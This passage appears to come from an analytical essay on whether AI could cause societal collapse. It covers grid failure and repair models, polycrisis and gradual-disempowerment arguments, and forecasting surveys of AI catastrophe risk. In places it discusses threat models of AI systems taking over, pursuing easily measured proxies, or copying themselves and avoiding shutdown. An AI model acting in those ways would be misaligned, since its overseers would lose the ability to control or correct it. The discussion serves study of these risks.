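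The risk is easy to miss because each service can look safe when inspected alone. Suppose ten regional grids each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they all run the same software and fail only when that software fails, the chance is 1 per cent. An inspector examining a single grid would find a 1 per cent chance of failure in both cases.

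Barriers can stop a failure from spreading. When the lines between Spain and France disconnected, for instance, almost all of France kept its power. But barriers don't help against a weakness that systems share, because it is already on both sides. The remedy for that is to use a variety of systems, or to fix the weakness everywhere before it causes a failure.

The blackout involved both mechanisms. The rising voltage spread so fast because many plants had the same fixed setting and disconnected at similar voltages. AI could strengthen both mechanisms, by finding a flaw in software that thousands of companies use and by helping an attacker move from one system to the next. If attacks become cheap enough, an attacker could also strike many unrelated targets on the same day without relying on either mechanism.

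Shared weaknesses are more worrying for recovery than failures that spread. A spreading failure usually stops somewhere, so unaffected neighbours can help, as France and Morocco helped Spain. If all three countries had shared a weakness, each might have had to restart alone.

### When repair fails

Spain restored power quickly partly because automatic protection had disconnected the generators before the voltage could damage them. Those disconnections drove the cascade, but they also meant that most of the work was switching equipment back on in the right order. If an attack destroyed large transformers, the country would need new ones, which can take more than a year to arrive. No known cyber-attack has destroyed large transformers across a country.

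Excessive voltage disappears once the grid loses power, but a hostile program may still be there when engineers try to restart the grid, or an attacker may break in again. Whether services recover then depends on whether engineers can repair systems faster than the attack damages them.

Suppose that a share *w* of a country's essential services is working. Each day, attacks knock out a fraction *b* of these, and crews repair a fraction *a* of the broken ones. The working share settles where damage and repair balance:

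a(1 − w) = bw, or w = a/(a + b)

If crews repair half of the broken services each day and attacks knock out 5 per cent of the working ones, the share of services working, *w*, settles at 91 per cent. Even if attacks knock out 50 per cent a day, *w* settles at 50 per cent.

But repair crews themselves need fuel, phones and electricity. If the speed of repair falls in proportion to *w*, the balance changes to

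aw(1 − w) = bw, or w = 1 − b/a

Now 90 per cent of services keep working with the first pair of numbers, but none do with the second. Services decline to zero once *b* reaches *a*, a threshold that the first calculation did not have. If attacks had so far been rare, a country just below this threshold could look nearly as robust as one far below it.

In this simplified model, even a huge attack causes only an outage if it stops while some services still work, because repair then gradually restores the rest. Collapse requires damage that keeps outpacing repair. A country that has lost every service needs either outside help or equipment that can start by itself, and Spain had both. Whether an outage becomes a collapse therefore depends much more on recovery time than on how many people lose power. Nearly everyone in mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and almost all had it back within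 a day. Hacker and colleagues similarly include potential irreversibility among their criteria for systemic risk.

During a long wait for power, people depend on stored supplies. Hospitals have fuel for their generators, shops have some food, and many towns have water in tanks, but none of these lasts for months. The best evidence from a rich country's territory comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017 and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months. The government and courts still survived, with a great deal of help from the mainland United States.

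No large country has lost power for months with nobody able to help. People might share food and organise their own repairs, or order might break down once the water ran out. Shorter outages can't show which would happen, so the last step in the argument, from a long outage to collapse, rests mostly on judgement.

### AI on the side of defence and repair

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find weaknesses, and then fix them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of Linux, which runs much of the world's computing, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that he also said AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. This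 reduces *b*, and AI could also increase *a*, for example by helping engineers to trace a fault or plan the order of a restart.

Attackers may still gain more, at least for a while. Dave Chismon, also of the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, but a hospital cannot let one experiment on its own systems. Fixes also have to be installed, and power stations often run old equipment that operators are reluctant to stop for an update.

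Access to the best models gives defenders a head start, because OpenAI and its competitors can restrict who uses them for hacking. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that these models trailed the best by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. It warned that these results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the larger jumps of spring 2026.

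The record of real attacks is still short. When the NCSC issued its warnings in September, no rise in attacks had been observed to match the record number of fixes. By 24 November the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None exploited a new kind of weakness. Some of the attackers might have struck without AI, so the rise does not measure how many attacks AI has caused.

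Horne blamed the danger on old vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers can now find on a huge scale. If he is right, AI and neglected security both cause the danger, and the neglect is easier to remove. ENTSO-E's panel similarly concluded that engineers could have corrected the Spanish grid's faults with existing technology.

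## Many smaller AI harms adding up: the polycrisis and gradual disempowerment arguments

Most countries could survive a cyber-attack on their power grid, a recession or a flood of false news if each came alone. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that AI could cause many such harms at around the same time, and that they would do far more damage together than separately. Hawking warned of a single cause, a machine that redesigns itself, while these newer warnings involve feedback loops, cascades and weak institutions. Critics cite the same factors when they say that nobody can isolate a technology's effects.

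The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, a sudden, large event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the *accumulative* route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes "unrecoverable collapse". She compares the second route to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but add up to a significant total.

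Kasirzadeh's thought experiment is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous pathogens, and faked evidence has made public debate almost impossible. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself, but once enough of them have accumulated, a modest shock could. She leaves open how much damage that would take.

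### Bales's polycrisis

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales divides a similar argument into three claims, which makes it easier to test. He uses "polycrisis" to mean a set of harms that make one another worse. He argues that AI causing one is plausible enough to study, not that it is probable, and compares his work to NASA's when it looks for ways a space mission could fail.

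Bales's assumptions exclude the most dramatic scenarios. In his scenario, many governments and companies share power, and none can ignore all the others. Change is fast, but people can still follow it with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. No AI system pursues a goal so single-mindedly that it would conquer the world to achieve it. But Bales does assume that AI will soon equal or exceed people at many tasks and spread through the economy, armies and research.

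The first claim, which he calls HARMS, is that AI will do several kinds of damage: cyber-attacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Accidents could become worse even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, because one mistake in a highly connected system may bring down the whole system.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. Bales called the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary when he finished the paper in February 2025, but the British tests of December 2026 show that this is no longer true. Payroll data suggest there are fewer openings for young people in exposed occupations, but national unemployment is low. Bales thinks disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on elections by the time he wrote. Still, his argument requires only some of the harms to occur, and HARMS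 is the best supported of his three claims.

The second claim, INTERACTION, is that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales proposes a general mechanism for this, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond and so make all the others worse. He uses this mechanism instead of arguing pair by pair, for example that cyber-attacks could leak the knowledge needed to make weapons.

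Bales describes four ways this could happen. First, the social contract could break. Drawing on Peter Turchin and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, he argues that rising inequality makes more people compete for places in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a resentful public, and the conflict weakens the state. Second, institutions can become exhausted, as British hospitals did at the peaks of the Covid pandemic, when they had little capacity left for anything else. Third, rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so the most powerful people may have the least reason to act. Fourth, if disinformation spreads, citizens may not agree on what has gone wrong.

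All four are believable, but the pandemic is also evidence for the opposite effect. Britain began vaccinating people less than nine months after its first lockdown, and the research behind those vaccines is useful against other diseases. Bales recognises that harms can have helpful consequences, and suggests in a footnote that dramatic AI accidents could lead to careful regulation, which might then reduce other harms. He also mentions that AI could strengthen cyber-defence and the state. He sets these effects aside because he wants to explore the worst cases, where he expects the harmful effects to dominate.

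That is a reasonable way to explore a scenario, but it can't establish how likely the scenario is, because it assumes the answer to the most important question, which is whether damage makes a society better or worse at responding.

### When the whole exceeds the sum

A small invented model shows how much depends on that answer. Suppose each AI harm does 4 points of damage, on a scale of 100, to a society that responds at full strength. Suppose also that each point of total damage, H, removes 1 per cent of society's capacity to respond, and that halving the capacity doubles the damage. Then n harms do

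H = 4n/(1 − H/100)

Four harms do 20 points of damage, rather than the 16 they would do if they simply added up, and six do 40 rather than 24. With seven harms the equation has no solution, because each round of damage leaves less capacity to absorb the next until none is left.

The seventh harm is no larger than the other six, so this is a simple version of the modest trigger in Kasirzadeh's argument. Removing any one of the seven would have prevented the collapse, so each has an attributable fraction of 100 per cent. It would be pointless to ask which harm was the real cause, but a government could still have prevented the collapse by dealing with whichever harm was easiest to remove.

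Now suppose that people learn from damage, so that each point adds 1 per cent to society's capacity. The minus sign becomes a plus, and the seven harms do about 23 points of damage, compared with 28 if they had no effect on capacity. Real societies probably both learn from damage and are weakened by it. A city, for example, may learn a lot from one flood but be worn out by the fifth in a year.

In their failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki correct a common way of putting this. If all losses are in the same units and none is counted twice, the expected total always equals the sum of the expected parts, however strongly the parts interact. In the six-harm case, each harm does about 6.7 points of damage, for a total of 40. The mistake is to estimate each harm as if the others were absent and then add up the results.

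Evidence that the harms on Bales's list interact would be hard to find, because AI is a confounder that contributes to all of them. As AI spread, we would expect unemployment and disinformation to rise together even if neither affected the other.

### Economies, states and cultures that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches an equally bleak conclusion without assuming a crisis. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles better or more cheaply, that need disappears, and the systems may drift away from what people want even if every AI does what its owner asked.

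For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American economic output has gone to pay for labour, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of demand. People who lose their wages also lose most of their influence over what companies produce. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose out to competitors that don't. The shift away from human labour could begin before AI can do the work, because students and employers have little reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over.

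For states, the main comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on oil or other income that doesn't come from taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to those citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. It might also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. In culture, an ideology that badly harmed its followers has been limited by its need for living people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them.

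Kulveit and colleagues argue that repairing one system can weaken another. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer relied on them.

They describe two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live well, perhaps better than now, but their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the second outcome as a flowchart, in which capable AI leads to wide use, then to lost jobs, and then to people being unable to pay for basic needs. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would come late in the chain, in making sure people's needs are met. Rich countries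 already do this for millions of people without jobs, so losing a job doesn't automatically leave people unable to pay for basic needs, but no country has had to do this for nearly everyone.

The weakest part of the argument may be the claim that systems serve people mainly because the systems need them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it. Several of the Gulf monarchies were also monarchies before oil, so the link between oil and unresponsive government partly reflects institutions that predate the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them more than they court the young. Votes therefore seem to protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while most other citizens still work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply, correctly, that no state has ever been able to do without nearly all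 its citizens' labour, so nobody has direct evidence on the question.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group are still technological determinists, because they include only the feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. The people AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects results to differ between places. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, while China's Communist Party can control deployment tightly.

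The charge is only partly fair. Citizens do resist surveillance in Kasirzadeh's account, but their resistance only provokes more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but think that an AI-equipped security service could stop either early. They also address differences between countries, arguing that those that hold back may fall behind those that don't. Jedlička himself admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and warns against survivorship bias, since people who look back on how societies coped with new technology necessarily belong to one that did.

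Resistance might not make the future safer either. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. The expectation of very powerful machines could set off such an upheaval before anyone has built them, a possibility he calls the "social singularity". A violent version would look much more like societal collapse than anything in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

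### Collapse, tyranny or rule by machines

Bales's third claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the interacting harms will destroy humanity's long-term potential, and he suggests three ways this could happen. He drops his starting assumptions here because the harms could change the world those assumptions describe.

On the first route, power becomes extremely concentrated. A few people, companies or countries get most of the benefit from AI and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it, while everyone else is too divided to stop them. On the second, which Bales calls systemic control loss, groups that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until AI makes most of the decisions that matter. These systems might compete ruthlessly for the groups they serve, or pursue things that are easy to measure instead of things people care about. Bales gives the example of a researcher who raises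 their citation count by publishing papers with errors, so that others will write replies. The third route is a takeover by power-seeking AI, which would be easier in a divided society with concentrated power.

| Argument | What happens to institutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh: accumulative risk | They weaken, then fail together after a trigger | Collapse, supposedly permanent |
| Bales: power concentration | The strongest survive and serve a few people | Lasting rule by a few |
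| Bales: systemic control loss | They keep running, with AI making the main decisions | Disempowerment |
| Bales: takeover | AI systems seize control of them | Disempowerment or extinction |
| Kulveit and colleagues: relative | They work well by the usual measures | Disempowerment in comfort |
| Kulveit and colleagues: absolute | They stop supplying what people need | Disempowerment, perhaps extinction |

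Only Kasirzadeh's argument ends in collapse. All three of Bales's routes end with somebody or something firmly in charge, although the word "polycrisis" suggests a society falling apart. He mentions collapse-like endings only in a footnote, which may be the part of his paper most relevant to whether AI could make society collapse. There he notes that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war, and that AI might help to develop weapons deadlier than nuclear ones.

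His second and third claims are also in tension. INTERACTION requires states to become less capable, whereas a lasting dictatorship requires a very capable one. Bales notices this and answers that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or that a weakened state could fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. Both patterns have occurred without AI, but each adds a step to the argument.

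Sienicki and Sienicki describe a different sequence of steps for each outcome and want separate evidence for every step. In one sequence, a disaster has to spread, every attempt to stop it has to fail, and then every attempt at recovery has to fail. In the disempowerment sequence, which doesn't require a disaster, people would hand over important decisions, lose influence as a result, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back. Handing over decisions is already common, but it is weak evidence of disempowerment because someone who delegates a decision can usually take it back.

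The evidence gets thinner towards the end of either chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90 per cent chance that AI does several kinds of serious harm, a 40 per cent chance that these then badly weaken society's ability to respond, a 20 per cent chance that a small group then takes control, and a 10 per cent chance that its rule is then permanent. The chance of all four is about 0.7 per cent. Certainty about the first step would raise this only to 0.8 per cent, while doubling the chance of permanence would double it. Yet nearly all the available evidence is about the first step. Other routes would add to the total, so a low figure for this one wouldn't show that the overall risk is low.

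All three papers are about existential catastrophe, so their arguments depend on the collapse being permanent. Evidence of permanence is hard to find, since even a collapse that had lasted a century could still end in recovery. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook that adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction, cites an argument that an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. If that is right, the accumulative route is unlikely to end in existential catastrophe. It could still lead to a collapse that took generations to repair, which is the claim in popular versions of the warnings.

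### Many causes and the original objection

These arguments answer part of the objection from complexity. The strength of institutions is central to Bales's model, so he does not treat AI as an external shock to society, and he agrees with critics who say that causes interact.

Splitting one cause into seven gives a better description of what might happen, but inequality, distrust and cyber-attacks all existed before AI, and none of the three papers estimates how a society with those problems would fare without AI. Bales also defines his third claim so that it can be true even if the interactions don't make the difference between catastrophe and survival, although he concentrates on cases where they do.

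Combining many harms also makes the claim harder to refute. If disinformation turns out to be harmless, six other harms remain. Weaker governments would fit INTERACTION, and stronger ones would fit the concentration of power. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she sets no threshold for collapse, so ten quiet years would fit her hypothesis too. Bales can reply that he claims only plausibility, and that a failure can still be possible even if it hasn't happened yet. That defence works, but a claim of plausibility gives very little indication of what to expect.

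More specific versions of these arguments could be tested. INTERACTION implies that a place hit by one AI harm should cope worse with the next, unrelated problem. Researchers could compare how well hospitals hit by a serious cyber-attack and similar hospitals that weren't hit handle the following winter's flu. If the attacked hospitals did equally well or better, and the same was true of councils, banks and power companies, the mechanism would look much less plausible.

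Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major company decisions AI mostly makes, how complicated laws become, and how well democratic procedures still influence results. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 40 per cent in several countries and their governments still followed voters' wishes as closely as before, that would be strong evidence against the idea that governments serve people because governments need their work. Labour's share had barely moved when they wrote, so the idea had not really been tested.

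For the accumulative hypothesis, someone would first have to define what level of damage counts as critical, before society reaches it. Kasirzadeh lists methods for doing this, including expert consensus and continuous monitoring, but leaves others to carry them out.

### Slow institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the technology. AI may well find promising drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They regard the belief that superintelligence will quickly overcome such obstacles as technological determinism. They find this belief among the heads of AI companies and even among some of the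 industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down.

Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society.

If they are right about the pace, the danger from interacting harms is much smaller. In the invented model above, seven harms at once destroy all of society's capacity to respond. If the same seven came one at a time, with a full recovery after each, each would do about 4.2 points of damage. The damage would total about 29 points over many years, and society would not collapse.

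Bales can fairly reply that he already assumes people can keep up with the changes, and that his four mechanisms weaken the institutions that are supposed to slow AI down. A drug regulator that had lost its staff and the public's trust might still delay new medicines, but it would struggle to stop people from taking untested ones. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why institutions need serious reform as well as protection. Some of that reform would remove obstacles, since they want faster and more efficient drug testing. They need a way to distinguish protective delays from those that only waste time, and their announcement, which sets out a research programme, doesn't yet offer one.

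The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is deeper, because gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on speed. Each company or ministry that removes a human check gains a small advantage, and the losses of human influence add up even if they take fifty years. Kapoor and colleagues can point out that competition doesn't remove a check that the law imposes on everyone, since a company that skipped its clinical trials couldn't sell the drug. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that countries compete too, and that governments may drop rules that slow their growth or weaken their militaries. Countries have kept expensive safety rules for decades, but they have also cut taxes and regulations to attract business from their neighbours. Which effect will prevail for AI probably depends on how large an advantage removing the checks gives, which nobody has measured.

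Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences against AI's dangers and call resilience the most neglected of them. Bales largely agrees about resilience, tentatively recommending that we protect society's ability to deal with problems thoughtfully and cooperatively, and also that we prevent power from becoming concentrated. In the model, a society that lost only half a per cent of its capacity for each point of damage would survive all seven harms, with about 34 points of damage. The case for resilience therefore doesn't depend on knowing which harm would finally cause collapse, or even on whether AI causes that harm.

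Resilience would help less against disempowerment if people remained comfortable, because there would be no shock to recover from. Spare hospital beds and backup generators would not give voters influence over a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. But they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more the limits cost, the more companies and countries will try to get around them. They also write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

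## Forecasts of AI catastrophe, and deciding without an agreed cause

Bales and Kasirzadeh argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, but neither gives a probability. Other researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate one. The typical answer ranges from about one in a thousand to one in two, depending on the group surveyed and the definition of catastrophe.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

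The most careful early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other 80 were superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, and then joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. They could revise their answers along the way. Prizes rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about outcomes as distant as 2100, which would not be known in time to award prizes, the organisers rewarded people who best predicted the other participants' answers.

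A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet the threshold for catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over several decades.

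The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 per cent, and of extinction caused by AI at 0.38 per cent. The median AI expert put these chances at 12 and 3 per cent. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI roughly ten times as likely to cause extinction.

In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Better judges may worry less, although the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The sample of experts was not neutral either, since about 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

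Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, and makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they could not be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, the paper notes that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. However, anyone who expects danger only from much more capable machines would do the same, and the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts either.

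### Eight more weeks of argument

Some participants complained that others had made little effort, and everyone had dozens of questions to answer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore tried again in spring 2023 with AI as the only subject, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

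The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, close to the top of Musk's range. Six of the worried group had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention, not because of the debate.

The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by testers that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides.

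The groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore concerns how fast things will change.

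### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting questions, counting different dates separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
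| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all came largely from the same rapid improvement in language models. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, would be valid only if the results were independent.

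Across all the questions checked, the experts were about as accurate as the other group. Both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

Underestimating AI progress matters for the long-term estimates because participants thought the danger depended on that progress. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction through AI by 2100 at 1 per cent if artificial general intelligence (AI that could cheaply replace human labour) arrived by 2070, compared with 0.225 per cent without that condition. The same condition raised the experts' estimate from 2 to 6 per cent. A superforecaster who now felt certain that such AI would arrive by 2070 should therefore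 raise their estimate more than fourfold, but it would still be only a sixth of the experts' figure. The two groups also disagree about whether very capable AI would kill people, and faster progress doesn't settle that.

Forecasters' short-term accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of risk by 2100. So the check is a good reason to distrust both groups' timing, but it doesn't show which group was right about extinction.

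### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026, which, like the tournament, defined a catastrophe as at least 10 per cent of humanity dying within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if it by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

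The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put its probability at 70 per cent and experts at 62 per cent, so the superforecasters don't dismiss every danger from AI. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber-attacks.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if nobody took new precautions. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's threshold, or $100 billion in losses and no deaths.

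The 18 risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If the experts were mostly imagining the same few disasters under different names, the chance might not be much higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

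The most frequently quoted survey is an older one, from 2023, in which Katja Grace and co-authors questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one version of their question, they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the average was 16.2 per cent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took a doomer's perspective.

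Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent, so the figure can't be due to committed worriers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports instead that the experts least familiar with AI safety are the least concerned. Even if that pattern is general, it doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to learn about it.

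In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking more than 4,000 researchers in 2024 to name their greatest worry, rather than to estimate probabilities. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. This is consistent with Grace's result, because someone can see a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud or fake news that is already happening.

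Forecasts of AI catastrophe can depend more on who answers than on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 per cent. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than average. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes the answers of 241 AI models. The models learned from human writing that includes this debate, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

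Hardly any of these questions are about societal collapse. A population can lose a tenth or more of its people and keep its institutions, as happened in much of Europe after the Black Death, and institutions can fail even when fewer people die. Rosenberg and colleagues did include "unrecoverable collapse", but they defined it as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. World output was about $100 trillion in 2022. A collapse on the scale of Rome's, followed by ten thousand years of poverty, would not have counted. These surveys therefore give no usable estimate of the chance that AI will cause an ordinary collapse.

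### Kemp's civilisations as a base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Luke Kemp's list of ancient civilisations, with its average lifespan of about 340 years, seems to offer one. If the risk were the same every year, it would be 1/340, or about 0.3 per cent. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the chance that a given civilisation would end would be

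1 − e^(−74/340) ≈ 20%

This measures something different from a survey, although it looks more objective. Kemp's list includes endings that were hardly collapses, such as the Qin dynasty's. It also counts civilisations separately, whereas warnings about AI usually concern the whole world. The chance that all civilisations fail together depends on how closely their risks are linked, as with the ten power grids, and that can't be worked out from ancient lifespans.

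The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful. In 2023 Kemp, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others analysed 324 premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. None of those states had AI, so their record could at best suggest p0, the risk without AI. It is a poor guide even to that, because those states had neither modern medicine and fertilisers nor nuclear weapons.

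The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 project also started from different historical patterns. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of less intelligent animals, such as the large mammals of most continents. As with the counts of inventions and of human species, the answer depends largely on which comparison is used.

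### Where the causal question goes

The tournament asked whether AI would cause a catastrophe, so every forecaster had to decide what counted as causing one, even though they could give a probability without explaining how AI would do the damage.

Two forecasters can agree on how likely every event is and still give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because they disagree about which events count. Suppose both see a 1 per cent chance that an uncontrolled AI system kills a tenth of humanity, a 2 per cent chance that terrorists do so with a virus that AI helped them design, and a 3 per cent chance of an equally deadly war in which faulty AI warnings play a part. Suppose also that at most one of these can happen. A forecaster who counts only the first as an AI catastrophe will put the risk at 1 per cent, while one who counts all three will put it at 6 per cent.

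Something like this happened in the 2026 panel. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming rapid AI progress. Those who gave higher shares argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the remaining dangers as separate from AI. The median doesn't show this disagreement, which is again about entangled causes.

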